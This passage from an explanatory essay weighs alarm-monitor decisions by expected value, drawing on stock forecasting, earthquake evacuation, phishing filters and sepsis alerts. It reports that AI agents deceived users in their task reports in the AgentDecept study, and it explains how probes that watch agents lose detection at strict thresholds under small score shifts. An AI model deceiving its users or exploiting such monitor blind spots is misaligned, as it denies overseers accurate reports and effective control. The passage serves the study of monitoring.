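Now suppose a dangerous run causes a loss of 500 units, so the threshold probability is 0.2% and the required ratio is about 2. An engineer reviewing ten past incidents notices that in three of them the agent changed file permissions early in the run. The same sign appears in 100 of 1,000 harmless runs. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a p-value of about 7%, so the sign is not significant at the 5% level.

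Its estimated likelihood ratio is 30% divided by 10%, or 3, above the required 2. If the estimate is right, the sign will appear each day in 3 of the 10 dangerous runs and 999 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Pausing them all would lose 1,002 units but avert a loss of 1,500, for a net gain of 498. A company that ignored every sign with a p-value above 5% would miss that gain.

But the estimate depends on only three incidents, and with one fewer the ratio would be right at the bar. The engineer also noticed this sign because it looked common among the incidents, so some of its apparent strength is probably due to luck.

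A sceptic can allow for this with a prior, a belief about the sign held before seeing the data. Suppose the sceptic starts out expecting the sign to be no more common in dangerous runs than in harmless ones, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen $m$ incidents with the sign in 10% of them. After the ten real incidents, their estimate of the detection rate is

$$\frac{3+0.1m}{10+m}$$

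The harmless rate comes from 1,000 runs, so for simplicity the table below treats it as known.

| Weight of the prior (incidents) | Estimated detection rate | Likelihood ratio | Expected daily result of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.0 | +498 |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3 | +165 |
| 10 | 20% | 2.0 | −1 |
| 20 | 17% | 1.7 | −167 |

The decision on whether to act changes when the prior gets as much weight as the ten incidents. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to give the prior a weight of 5 or 20, and the p-value of 7% doesn't help them choose.

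### Claxton's argument

The health economist Karl Claxton made the general case against using significance tests for decisions like this in *The Irrelevance of Inference* (1999). He argued that health services deciding whether to adopt a new treatment should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit on current evidence, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant.

The argument depends on the fact that a health service can't avoid choosing. If it rejects a new treatment because the evidence isn't significant, its patients get the old treatment, which on the same evidence is probably worse, and the service gives up expected health benefits to follow an arbitrary convention. Claxton thought uncertainty mattered to the separate decision of whether to pay for more research. Research is worth paying for only if its results could change the choice of treatment, and its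 value depends on how likely that is and how much is at stake.

The engineer's sign is an example of how the two decisions can differ. Suppose the sign is either useless, appearing in 10% of dangerous runs, or useful, appearing in 30%. Pausing because of it loses 500 units a day if it is useless and gains 498 if it is useful. Finding it in exactly 3 of 10 incidents is about 4.6 times as probable if it is useful.

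If the company initially gave the sign a 20% chance of being useful, it should now give it about 54%. Pausing then has an expected gain of about 36 units a day, so the company should start pausing. Learning whether the sign is useful is worth about 231 units a day, because there is a 46% chance that it is useless and finding that out would save 500 units a day. If the company had started at 10%, it would now be at 34%. Pausing would have an expected loss of about 160 units a day, so the company should hold off, but learning the truth would still be worth about 170 units a day. Research is well worth doing in both cases.

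### What significance tests are still good for

One reply to Claxton is that significance tests protect people who search through many signals. Suppose the engineer had checked 40 useless signs, each present in 10% of harmless runs. Each would have about a 7% chance of appearing in at least 3 of the 10 incidents, so about three would look as good as the one in the example. A common remedy is to divide the 5% level by the number of signs checked, which here means a sign would have to appear in at least 6 of the 10 incidents to pass. But a useful sign that appears in 30% of dangerous runs would pass less than 5% of the time, so the company would discard nearly all signs of that strength.

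Claxton's approach can instead use the prior to account for a search. In the two-possibility example, the sign justifies a pause only if the company initially gave it at least an 18% chance of being useful. That may be far too high for a sign that an engineer found by searching through 40 candidates. But the company has to choose the prior honestly, and the engineer may not remember how many signs they looked at. A strict test is a crude substitute, but it is easier to enforce.

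Another reply is that vendors may try to sell monitors they know are useless. If a company bought any monitor with a positive estimated value, such a vendor might need only a little luck to make a sale. The economist Aleksey Tetenov's *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016), whose main application is drug approval, shows that a regulator can deter applicants who know their product is bad by committing in advance to a significance test. The right level for the test is the cost of a trial divided by the applicant's profit from approval. If a trial costs \$50,000 and approval is worth \$1 million, the level is 5%. Someone with a useless product then has at most a 5% chance of winning \$1 million, so their expected gain is no more than the \$50,000 they spend on the trial.

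This is a good argument for testing, but it doesn't support a universal 5% level. If approval were worth \$100 million, the level should be 0.05%. The deterrent fails if a vendor can try dozens of analyses on one trial's data, so the buyer also has to choose the analysis in advance. A company with no reason to distrust its own engineers doesn't need the deterrent.

Finally, some decisions are expensive to reverse. Suppose the company puts the sign's chance of being useful at 54%, and a separate study will settle the question in ten days. By waiting, the company gives up an expected gain of about 364 units. But if acting has a set-up cost that the company can't recover, waiting also gives it a 46% chance of avoiding that cost. If the set-up costs more than about 790 units, the company should wait, even though acting today has a positive expected daily gain. Claxton's rule therefore needs an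 extra term for the cost of changing course. That term depends on two things a p-value doesn't measure, the set-up cost and how soon better evidence will arrive.

### Evidence from investors

Financial forecasts are a useful check on this because researchers can calculate what an investor would have earned by following them. In *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, Leitch and Tanner (1991) asked why profit-seeking firms pay for professional forecasts that, by the usual measures of error, are often about as accurate as a naive model's. They found that these measures were only very weakly related to the profits the forecasts would have produced. For interest rates, the measure that tracked profits well was how often a forecast got the direction of the change right.

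An extreme teaching example from The Economics Network compares two forecasts, one with a mean squared error about 4,000 times the other's. Only the forecast with the larger error predicts direction significantly better than chance, so an investor who only has to decide whether to buy or sell should prefer it. *Economic and statistical measures of forecast accuracy* (2000) criticizes standard textbooks on economic forecasting for hardly mentioning the idea of evaluating forecasts by the decisions they support, which meteorologists had long done.

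Stock returns are a good test of whether a weak signal can be valuable. The usual measure of predictability is $R^2$, the share of the variation in returns that a forecast explains. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, forecast returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for periods between 1927 and 2005, using only earlier data for each date. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch had argued that forecasts of this kind almost always did worse than predicting the historical average return.

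Campbell and Thompson added two common-sense restrictions. They ignored a variable whenever its estimated effect had the opposite sign from what theory predicts, and they replaced any forecast that stocks would do worse than safe assets with a forecast of zero excess return. In the early 1930s, the unrestricted method had predicted poor returns because stocks were cheap relative to earnings, although theory implies the opposite. With the restrictions, forecasts from most of the variables they tried were slightly more accurate than the historical average. A ratio of smoothed past earnings to current prices reduced the mean squared error of monthly forecasts by 0.43%.

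To judge whether 0.43% is worth having, they compared it with the return that an investor could earn without any forecast. The Sharpe ratio $S$ is an investment's average return above the safe rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return. Consider an investor who dislikes variance and chooses how much to put into stocks each month. Without the forecast, their average excess return is proportional to $S^2$. With it, they hold more stocks when the forecast is high and fewer when it is low, and their average excess return rises by a proportion

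$$\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}\times\frac{1+S^2}{S^2}\approx\frac{R^2}{S^2}$$

The monthly Sharpe ratio of US stocks since 1871 was 0.108, so its square, $S^2$, was about 1.2%. A forecast with an $R^2$ of 0.43% therefore raises the average excess return by about 36%. For a moderately risk-averse investor, that is about 1.7 percentage points a year.

Part of that gain is compensation for taking more risk. When Campbell and Thompson allowed for this and limited borrowing and short-selling, they often found gains worth about half a percentage point a year, before trading costs. They also used the formula to warn about forecasts with a large $R^2$. Such a forecast would make its user implausibly rich, so the most likely explanation is that someone searched through many variables and reported the best one.

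The investor benefits from such a weak signal because they can adjust their holdings by small amounts, whereas the company must either pause a run or continue it. A small improvement in a forecast is also large compared with the small return that stocks offer for their risk.

Kandel and Stambaugh (1995), in *On the Predictability of Stock Returns*, considered a Bayesian investor who divides money between stocks and cash. They found that the best allocation can depend heavily on the current value of a predictor such as the dividend yield, even when a standard test wouldn't reject the hypothesis that returns are unpredictable. In the version published in 1996, they reported that this could be true even if the investor's prior was weighted against predictability. The result is about what the investor should do given the data and the prior, so it doesn't show that real investors would have made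 money.

Jessica Wachter and Missaka Warusawitharana (2009) studied a sceptical investor using historical US returns. An investor who began with a 50% belief that the ratio of dividends to prices predicts returns would have raised it to 86% after seeing quarterly data from after the Second World War. Being able to use the predictor would have been worth 1.72% a year to that investor, and 1% a year to one who started at only 20%. Sceptical priors also forecast later returns better than priors with almost no content, a complete disbelief in predictability, or an ordinary regression. Scepticism shrinks the signal here as it does in the engineer's example, but enough of the signal remained to be useful.

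Other studies found significant predictability that brought no clear gain. Liu, Bu and colleagues, in *Are financial returns really predictable out-of-sample?*, used 12 economic variables to forecast monthly S&P 500 returns from 1967 to 2012. Forecasts that averaged several simple models reduced the mean squared error by 0.7% to 1% compared with the historical average, a significant improvement. The team then simulated an investor who bought the index when the forecast was positive and bet against it when the forecast was negative, and compared this investor with one who bought and sold at random in the same proportions. The first investor did not earn significantly more than the random one with any of the averaged forecasts.

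Among 36 models that each used a single variable, two earned significant profits, of 6.7% and 5.0% a year. Both had larger squared errors than the historical average, which fits what Leitch and Tanner found. But 36 tests at the 5% level would produce about two successes by chance.

Liu and colleagues conclude that stock returns are not predictable in any economically significant sense, which is stronger than their evidence allows. They tried their profit test on simulated returns that were predictable, with an $R^2$ of about 1.6%, higher than any they found in the real data. The test detected the profit in only about 30% of samples with 500 observations and 40% of samples with 750. Their real forecasts covered 552 months, so the test could easily have missed a real profit. Treating a non-significant profit as no profit is the same mistake as dismissing the engineer's sign because its p-value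 was 7%.

Their trading rule also ignores most of the information in a forecast. It has an investor hold the same position whether the forecast return is 0.1% or 2%, while Campbell and Thompson's investor would hold far more stock in the second case. Part of the disagreement between the two papers may therefore come from how their investors act on forecasts, not from the forecasts themselves. Cederburg, Johnson and O'Doherty found that a statistically strong predictor can be of little use to investors if its extreme readings tend to come when markets are most volatile.

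### The L'Aquila earthquake

The same problem can arise with strong signals. Earthquakes cluster, so a run of small ones raises the chance of a large one nearby over the following days. In early 2009 a series of small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, a city of about 70,000 people in central Italy. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at night and killed about 300 people. Afterwards many people asked whether the authorities should have evacuated the city.

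In *Are Short-Term Evacuations Warranted?*, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) combined a statistical forecast of earthquake clustering with estimates of how many people would die in the area's buildings, then weighed the lives an evacuation could be expected to save against its cost. They concluded that short-term evacuations are rarely cost-effective, even when the danger has risen far above its normal level.

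Some illustrative round numbers, not taken from their analysis, show why. Suppose that evacuating one resident for a day costs €100, that society will spend €2 million to prevent a death, and that a major earthquake would kill 1 in 250 residents. Evacuation is then worthwhile if the chance of a major earthquake that day is above 1.25%. Now suppose the normal chance is 1 in 100,000 a day, or about one such earthquake every three centuries, and the small earthquakes raise it a hundredfold to 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio of this signal is about 100, compared with 40 for the coding monitor in ordinary conditions, but it would have to be more than 1,200 to justify evacuating the city.

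If the authorities evacuated the city whenever the daily chance of a major earthquake reached 1 in 1,000, they would keep it empty for about 1,000 days for every major earthquake that occurred. At these prices, that would cost €7 billion and save about 280 people, or €25 million per life saved.

Risk varies widely between residents, however. If 1 in 20 people in the weakest buildings would die in a major earthquake, the threshold for evacuating them falls to 0.1%, the level the danger has reached in this example. Van Stiphout and his co-authors recommended targeting precautions at people in the most vulnerable buildings and on the worst ground.

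Some precautions less burdensome than evacuation might make sense for everyone. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major earthquake, keeping an average resident out of their house for a day is worth about €8. That is far less than an evacuation costs, but it may outweigh the nuisance of a night in the car. So even on days when ordering residents to leave was not worthwhile, it could have been worth telling them that the danger had risen.

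## Measuring error rates separately for each condition

Suppose the company tests its monitor over several months without recording which runs took place in ordinary conditions and which in altered ones. It finds that the monitor detects 74% of dangerous runs and flags 5.6% of harmless ones. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 13, well above the minimum of 5 needed to justify a pause. The company pauses every flagged run, which gains about 913 units per 10,000 runs.

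The company would do better to pause only the runs flagged in ordinary conditions, which would gain about 1,114 units per 10,000 runs. The extra 201 units are the value of knowing the condition, and they come entirely from ignoring alarms in altered conditions. Altered conditions cover a fifth of the runs but produce about 71% of the alarms, so ignoring those alarms would also remove most of the reviewers' work.

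The averages hold only for the mix of conditions in the test. The table below shows, in units per 10,000 runs, how the results change as altered conditions become more common. The last column compares using knowledge of the condition with either acting on every alarm or ignoring every alarm, whichever does better.

| Share of runs in altered conditions | Obey every alarm | Obey only ordinary alarms | Value of knowing the condition |
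|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 913 | 1,114 | 201 |
| 40% | 434 | 835 | 401 |
| 60% | −45 | 557 | 557 |
| 80% | −524 | 278 | 278 |

When the share is 60%, a company that looked only at the average would switch the monitor off and give up 557 units per 10,000 runs. One that had tested its monitor when the share was 20% would still expect a gain of 913.

If a dangerous run caused a loss of 500 units instead of 200, pausing flagged runs would be the best policy in both conditions, so knowing the condition would have no value.

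### Skill that comes only from pooling

Pooling can also make a monitor look better than it is in any condition. Imagine two equal-sized groups of cases, with a base rate of 1% in one and 10% in the other. A monitor gives every case in the safer group the same low score and every case in the riskier group the same high score. It cannot tell a dangerous case from a harmless one within either group, so its AUROC in each is 0.5. But about 91% of all dangerous cases are in the riskier group, compared with 48% of harmless ones, and the pooled AUROC is

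$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{0.909-0.476}{2}\approx 0.72$$

Hamill and Juras (2006) made this point in *Measuring forecast skill* with an imaginary planet that has two small islands and completely unpredictable weather. A forecaster there can do no better than draw temperatures at random from each island's usual range. They simulated 40,000 days on each island and scored the forecasts with three standard measures. All three scores should have been zero, but they rose as the two climates grew more different.

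For example, suppose the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, and each island's forecaster gives the local figure as the probability every day. The Brier skill score compares the squared error of these forecasts with the error from always forecasting the overall base rate of 50%, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect forecasts. The forecasters would score about 0.47.

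This inflation makes it harder to compare monitors, because a mediocre one and a good one can both get high scores. Hamill had seen the problem in one of his earlier papers, where a standard measure gave implausibly high scores to five-day wind forecasts. He and Juras recommend scoring each climate separately, then averaging the scores, weighted by number of cases, if someone needs a single figure. They expect charts of economic value to have the same problem.

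Base rates of deception also differ between AI agents. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as a notice from someone in authority or a corrupted file. An AI judge compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. Among the runs it could decide on, the judge found deception in 2.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If those two sets of runs were pooled, a monitor that only identified which model produced each run would have an AUROC of about 0.74.

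Such a monitor can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which group a case belongs to. In the example with base rates of 1% and 10%, suppose acting does 1 unit of harm and averting a danger prevents 20, so the threshold probability is 5%. Per 10,000 cases, always acting results in 10,000 units of harm, never acting in 11,000, and acting only on high scores in 6,000. For this user, the monitor prevents 4,000 units of harm compared with always acting, but someone who already knows the group gains nothing from it. It also doesn't help if the threshold is below 1% or above 10%, because the best action is then the same in both groups. The right baseline is therefore the best policy the user could follow without the monitor, given everything they already know, including the condition if they know it.

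Pooling conditions can also make a monitor look worse than it is within each one. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.92 in each of two equally common conditions with the same base rate, but all its scores in one condition are shifted up by three standard deviations of the harmless scores. Its pooled AUROC is only about 0.77. Setting a separate threshold for each condition would recover the lost performance.

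### A phishing filter that flagged a fifth of ordinary mail

Phishing emails impersonate someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money. Organisations often have no labelled legitimate mail of their own, partly because of privacy rules, so they set their phishing detectors' thresholds on public collections. Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *CyberCane*. They trained three detectors on an older phishing collection and legitimate mail from 2002, and set each threshold to flag 1% of legitimate mail. They then applied the detectors to DataPhish 2025, a recent collection of emails written by people and language models.

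The detectors flagged between 20.2% and 22.9% of the legitimate mail. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get over 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. The detectors still caught at least 98% of phishing, but an alarm's likelihood ratio was between 4 and 5, while the operator would have expected nearly 100. Their AUROC on the new mail was between 0.977 and 0.989, so they still ranked emails well, but their thresholds were in the wrong place. Even with a threshold above the score of every legitimate email in the calibration set, the best of the three detectors raised false alarms on 8.9% of the new mail.

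Hakim and colleagues then kept the source of legitimate mail the same and changed only the phishing, from human-written to AI-written. No detector's average false-alarm rate exceeded 1.2%, so the change in legitimate mail had caused the higher rates. How high they rose depended on which legitimate mail was used to set the threshold. Two of the detectors flagged 8.8% and 10.6% of the 2025 legitimate mail when their thresholds were set on a broad collection from 2008, but 71.7% and 93.6% when they were set on a single academic mailing list. Thresholds set on the 2025 mail kept false alarms on the older collections within the 1% target, on average.

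The team's own detector, CyberCane, scores an email by its similarity to known phishing, along with some fixed rules. Legitimate mail affects its threshold but not its scores. In the main test, it flagged 5.4% of legitimate mail, which is a large improvement but still more than five times the target. It caught 86.4% of phishing, giving a likelihood ratio of 16. The share of legitimate mail flagged rose to 26.9% when the threshold was set using the mailing list.

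An organisation with labelled legitimate mail of its own has a simpler solution: it can calibrate ordinary trained detectors on that mail. These detectors stay near the target and catch the most phishing. Without labels, an organisation can fit two bell curves to the scores of its incoming mail and treat the lower one as legitimate. Trained detectors adjusted this way, with thresholds first set on the 2002 or 2008 mail, flagged 5% to 10% of legitimate mail in the 2025 collection. This method worked much better when the team moved detectors between the older collections.

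An earlier version of the study reported an average that obscured a weak condition. A detector caught 99.1% of the phishing in its test set, but 96% of the test emails had a rewritten version in the training data. Among the 89 emails that didn't, it caught 82.1% of the phishing.

### How a small shift can remove most of the detection

*AgentDecept* also trained activation probes to detect false claims in agents' reports. On 37 Gemini agent runs with false claims and 295 without, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns (single steps in a run without deception), it detected only 18.9% of the runs with false claims. At 2% it detected 56.8%, and at 5% all of them.

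A monitor can have a high AUROC and still detect little at strict thresholds, because AUROC averages detection over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. A monitor that detected nothing at false-alarm rates below 2% and everything above that would have an AUROC of 0.98. Zhang and colleagues didn't test what happens when conditions change, but their figures suggest that a small drop in scores could sharply reduce detection at a strict threshold. If a change in the agent lowered all the probe's scores slightly, so that a threshold meant to flag 2% of neutral turns flagged only 1%, detection could fall from 57% to 19%, and an operator watching the false-alarm rate would probably think the monitor had improved because there were fewer false alarms.

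These figures don't give the likelihood ratio of an alarm, because the detection rates are per run and the false-alarm rates are per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns.

### Why counting sepsis alerts isn't enough

Wong and colleagues studied sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals before and during COVID-19. Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan decided to pause its alerts. In the letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Samuel Finlayson and colleagues linked that decision to dataset shift, in which a model performs worse because its cases have changed.

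The alert counts cannot confirm that explanation. Suppose that 5% of patients had sepsis before the pandemic, and the model flagged 60% of them and 6.3% of the others. That would produce the hospitals' initial 9% alert rate. The later rate of 21% could have arisen in two very different ways.

| | Patients with sepsis | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 5% | 6.3% | 33% |
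| After, if only the base rate changed | 27% | 6.3% | 78% |
| After, if only the false-alarm rate changed | 5% | 19% | 14% |

A hospital should trust its sepsis alerts more if the base rate of sepsis rose, and less if the false-alarm rate rose. To find out which happened, it would have to check how many flagged and unflagged patients had sepsis.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measured this kind of change for a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. The researchers applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. They estimated that, among 100 typical patients of whom 11 would develop sepsis, the model would miss one more of the 11 and wrongly flag seven more of the other 89 than in 2008 to 2010.

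Some changes in condition are predictable. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 13.6% of predictions reached the alert threshold in the first two hours of a hospital stay, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Part of that difference reflects real danger, because 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours. A hospital knows how long a patient has been there, so it could measure error rates separately for early and late alerts and set a threshold for each.

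### How many cases each condition needs

If a test on $n$ cases gives an error rate $p$, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

It takes about 3,000 harmless runs to measure a 2% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, and about 62 dangerous runs to measure an 80% detection rate to within ten points. But with a base rate of 1 dangerous run in 1,000, the company needs about 62,000 runs in each condition to find 62 dangerous ones. If it has 10,000 runs a day and a fifth of them are in altered conditions, collecting 62,000 altered runs would take about a month.

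Someone would also have to examine unflagged runs to find the dangerous ones that the monitor missed. If each examination cost 1 unit, labelling 62,000 runs would cost about as much as ten months of gains from knowing the condition.

The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure. When danger is this rare, almost every flagged run is harmless, so the share of all runs that the monitor flags is within a tenth of a percentage point of the false-alarm rate. The company can therefore estimate the rate by counting alarms, without labelling any runs. This method fails for sepsis, where the base rate may be high enough to account for much of a rise in alerts.

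A decision may also need less precision than a full evaluation. Suppose the monitor flags 40 of the first 200 runs after an update. That is 20%, with a margin of error of 5.5 points, so the false-alarm rate is probably at least 14.5%. At that rate, the monitor would have to detect about 73% of dangerous runs for pausing flagged runs to be worthwhile. If the company has good reason to think the monitor detects fewer, it can stop pausing flagged runs after half an hour of operation.

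The company could stage dangerous runs to estimate the detection rate without waiting for real incidents. Sixty-two staged runs in each condition would be feasible, but the measured rate would apply to real dangerous runs only if the staged runs were about as hard to detect.

Published tests often have fewer cases than this. *AgentDecept* reports a 56.8% detection rate on 37 deceptive runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 71%. One of the calibration sets in *CyberCane* contained 409 legitimate emails, so a threshold meant to flag 1% of them depended on roughly the four highest-scoring ones.

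Related cases also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. DataPhish 2025 contains four versions of each email, and when Hakim and colleagues accounted for this, their ranges for the false-alarm rates became about twice as wide. Narrowing the ranges to their original width would take about four times as many emails. A company would face the same problem if many of its runs came from one customer or repeated the same task.

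### Borrowing from other conditions

A company with many conditions will rarely have enough dangerous runs in each. If it relies only on the data from one condition, a few lucky or unlucky results can determine its estimate. If it pools everything, it misses real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each condition's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the condition has less data. If the monitor caught $x$ of $n$ dangerous runs in a condition, and its average detection rate across conditions is $\bar d$, the estimate is

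$$\frac{x+m\bar d}{n+m}$$

This is the formula that the sceptic used for the engineer's sign, with the average of the conditions in place of the sceptic's prior belief. The weight $m$ depends on how much the true detection rates differ between conditions. If their standard deviation is $\tau$, a common choice is

$$m=\frac{\bar d(1-\bar d)}{\tau^2}-1$$

With an average detection rate of 74% and a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, $m$ is about 10. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would be about 76, because when detection rates are similar across conditions, data from one condition is strong evidence about the others.

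Suppose the monitor flags 8% of harmless runs in a new condition and has caught 20% of the dangerous ones so far. The table uses $m=10$ and the required likelihood ratio of about 5.

| Dangerous runs caught | Estimate from this condition alone | Partially pooled estimate | Likelihood ratio after pooling | Pause flagged runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 56% | 7.0 | Yes |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 38% | 4.8 | No |
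| 10 of 50 | 20% | 29% | 3.6 | No |

After five dangerous runs, the poor result could easily be bad luck, so the company should keep obeying the alarms. After 20 dangerous runs, it has enough evidence to stop obeying them.

With a dozen or more conditions, the company can estimate $\tau$ from how much the observed rates vary beyond what chance would produce. With only two, it has to rely largely on judgement. Partial pooling also makes an unusual condition look more normal than it is, which matters for safety because a monitor may be at its worst in unusual conditions. The company can reduce this problem by pooling only similar conditions, such as the days after successive updates to the agent.

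### Conditions chosen after seeing the results

The estimates above assume that the company defined its conditions before looking at how the monitor performed in them. Otherwise, even a useless monitor can appear to have good periods. Suppose a monitor flags 20% of dangerous runs and 20% of harmless ones, with ten dangerous runs a day. On about a third of days, it will catch at least three of the ten by luck. An analyst who labels those "good days" will find a detection rate of 35% on them and a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, but the label will not help on future days.

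A dispute over US stock returns shows how easily a more subtle version of this can occur. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2023), in *Pockets of Predictability*, argued that returns are predictable only in short periods, or pockets, with long unpredictable stretches between them. They made each forecast $\hat r_t$ using only earlier data and compared it with the historical average $\bar r_t$ by calculating

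$$(r_t-\bar r_t)^2-(r_t-\hat r_t)^2$$

where $r_t$ is the actual return. The result is positive when the forecast is closer than the average. They smoothed these differences over time, and a pocket was a period in which they expected the forecast to do better.

Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the study in a paper also titled *Pockets of Predictability* and found that the original code had smoothed the differences in both directions. Whether a day was classified as in a pocket therefore depended partly on returns after that day, which no investor could have known. Correcting the error invalidated most of the original conclusions. The *Journal of Finance* published their replication in 2025.

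In their reply, Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024) accepted the correction and traced the error to old code that someone had compiled under the wrong name. The forecasts had not used future data. With the corrected code, the method found many very short pockets, some lasting a single day, which suggested that it was reacting to noise. To reduce this, they moved the forecasts two-thirds of the way towards zero and ignored pockets shorter than 21 trading days. They reported that their main conclusions held again with these changes. They also tested the pockets against simulations of how often pockets would appear by chance. Only 11 of 54 pockets passed this test for forecasts from the ratio of dividends to prices, and 7 of 20 passed for forecasts from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

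In *The Devil in the Details* (2025), Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues then identified nine choices in the revised method and tried 19,440 combinations of them. Most combinations produced forecasts that were not significantly more accurate than the historical average. One such choice, moving forecasts towards the historical average instead of zero, cut one strategy's risk-adjusted return from 4.51% to 1.05% a year. The forecasts had also become much less accurate since 1990.

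The combinations overlap heavily and aren't all equally sensible, so most of them failing doesn't prove that pockets are an illusion. But Farmer and his co-authors revised their method after the corrected original failed, then tested the revision on the same data. That data ended in 2016, so later returns would provide a fairer test.

Farmer and colleagues also argue that pockets may exist even if investors could not have spotted them in time. They compare pockets to recessions, which economists identify only months later. That argument is enough for a claim about how markets behave, but a company deciding whether to act on an alarm needs conditions it can recognise when the alarm goes off, such as the agent's version or the kind of task. The company can search old data for promising conditions, as long as it then measures the error rates on later runs that it didn't use in the search.

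Some statistical tests allow for the search. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2020), in *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, developed one for two forecasts whose relative accuracy may depend on some observable quantity $S_t$, such as market volatility. If $\Delta L_t$ is the difference between their losses at time $t$, the model is

$$\Delta L_t=\mu+\theta\cdot\mathbf 1(S_t\le\gamma)+u_t$$

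The average difference is $\mu$ when $S_t$ is above the cutoff $\gamma$ and $\mu+\theta$ otherwise. The term $u_t$ is random error. The test checks whether $\mu$ and $\theta$ are both zero, which would mean the forecasts are equally good in both states.

Nobody knows the cutoff in advance, and the usual significance tables don't apply when you try many cutoffs. Odendahl and her co-authors calculate the test statistic at every cutoff in a range that excludes the extremes. One version of their test compares the largest value with the maximum that would typically occur if the forecasts were always equally good. A company could adapt this to a monitor by replacing $\Delta L_t$ with the daily gain from obeying alarms, though it would need enough dangerous runs on both sides of the cutoff.

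They applied the test to forecasts of US stock returns from 1940 to 2017. When the market was volatile, forecasts from economic variables were significantly worse than a simple average of past returns. When it was calm, forecasts from a few of the variables were slightly better than that average. Tests that didn't allow accuracy to depend on volatility showed no significant difference between the forecasts.

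## Allowing for volatility in readings, danger and stakes

Noise weakens a monitor's evidence even when an individual score looks the same as before. To see by how much, suppose that the scores of harmless runs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and the scores of dangerous runs follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation $s$. The likelihood ratio of a score $x$ is the height of the dangerous curve at $x$ divided by the height of the harmless one:

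$$\frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2s^2}}{e^{-x^2/2s^2}}=\exp\left(\frac{x^2-(x-2)^2}{2s^2}\right)=\exp\left(\frac{2x-2}{s^2}\right)$$

A score of 3 therefore has a ratio of about 55 when $s$ is 1, but only 2.7 when $s$ is 2. If 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous, the first ratio raises the chance of danger to 5.2% and the second to 0.27%. The company with the coding agents should pause a run when that chance exceeds 0.5%, so the same score justifies a pause in quiet conditions but not in noisy ones.

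As in the earlier bell-curve example, noisier scores cause more false alarms at a fixed threshold. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless runs when $s$ is 1, but 12% when $s$ is 2. Unlike in that example, the detection rate also rises, from 37% to 44%, because the threshold is above the average dangerous score and a wider curve puts more scores beyond it. An alarm's likelihood ratio still falls from 37 to 3.6, below the 5 or so that the company needs. An operator who tested the monitor only on staged attacks would think it had improved, because they would see the higher detection rate but not the extra false alarms.

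The company can respond by raising the threshold. If it needs a ratio of $R$, it should pause runs that score above

$$x=1+\frac{s^2\ln R}{2}$$

For a ratio of 5, this threshold is 1.8 when $s$ is 1 and 4.2 when $s$ is 2. With 10,000 runs a day, the monitor gains about 794 units a day when $s$ is 1. If the noise doubles and the company keeps the threshold at 1.8, it loses about 758 units a day. Raising the threshold to 4.2 produces a gain of about 92 units a day instead, but the monitor then catches only 13% of dangerous runs, because recalibration can't recover the information lost to noise. Averaging four independent scores for each run would bring $s$ back down to 1, but errors in repeated scores of the same run are often related.

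### When the noise level is unknown

Now suppose the company knows only that conditions are quiet ($s=1$) 80% of the time and noisy ($s=2$) the other 20%. To find the likelihood ratio of a score, it must average the quiet and noisy curves for dangerous runs, do the same for harmless runs, and divide the first average by the second. The table shows the result.

| Score | Ratio if quiet | Ratio if noisy | Ratio if unknown | Chance that conditions are noisy, given the score |
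|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 36% |
| 3 | 55 | 2.7 | 14 | 78% |
| 4 | 403 | 4.5 | 12 | 97% |
| 5 | 2,981 | 7.4 | 9.4 | 99.7% |
| 6 | 22,026 | 12 | 12 | over 99.9% |

A higher score can be weaker evidence of danger. The ratio peaks at a score of about 3.3, falls until about 5 and then rises again. When the monitor isn't noisy, a harmless run would almost never score 5 and a dangerous run rarely would, so a score of 5 is mostly evidence that the monitor has become noisy.

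This wouldn't change any decisions for the scores in the table at the company's current stakes, because all of them have a ratio above 5. But if the loss from a dangerous run were 100 units instead of 200, the company would need a ratio of about 10 to justify a pause. It should then pause a run that scores 3 or 4 and let one that scores 5 continue, which no single threshold can do.

The exact figures again depend on the tails of the curves. The dip shrinks if the company can judge the noise level another way, such as from the spread of recent scores.

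### What volatility does to a forecast's value

Investors face a similar problem. Consider an investor who forecasts that stocks will return $m$ more than cash next month, with variance $v$. If they put a share $w$ of their money into stocks, and $g$ measures how much they dislike risk, they value the result at

$$wm-\frac{g}{2}w^2v$$

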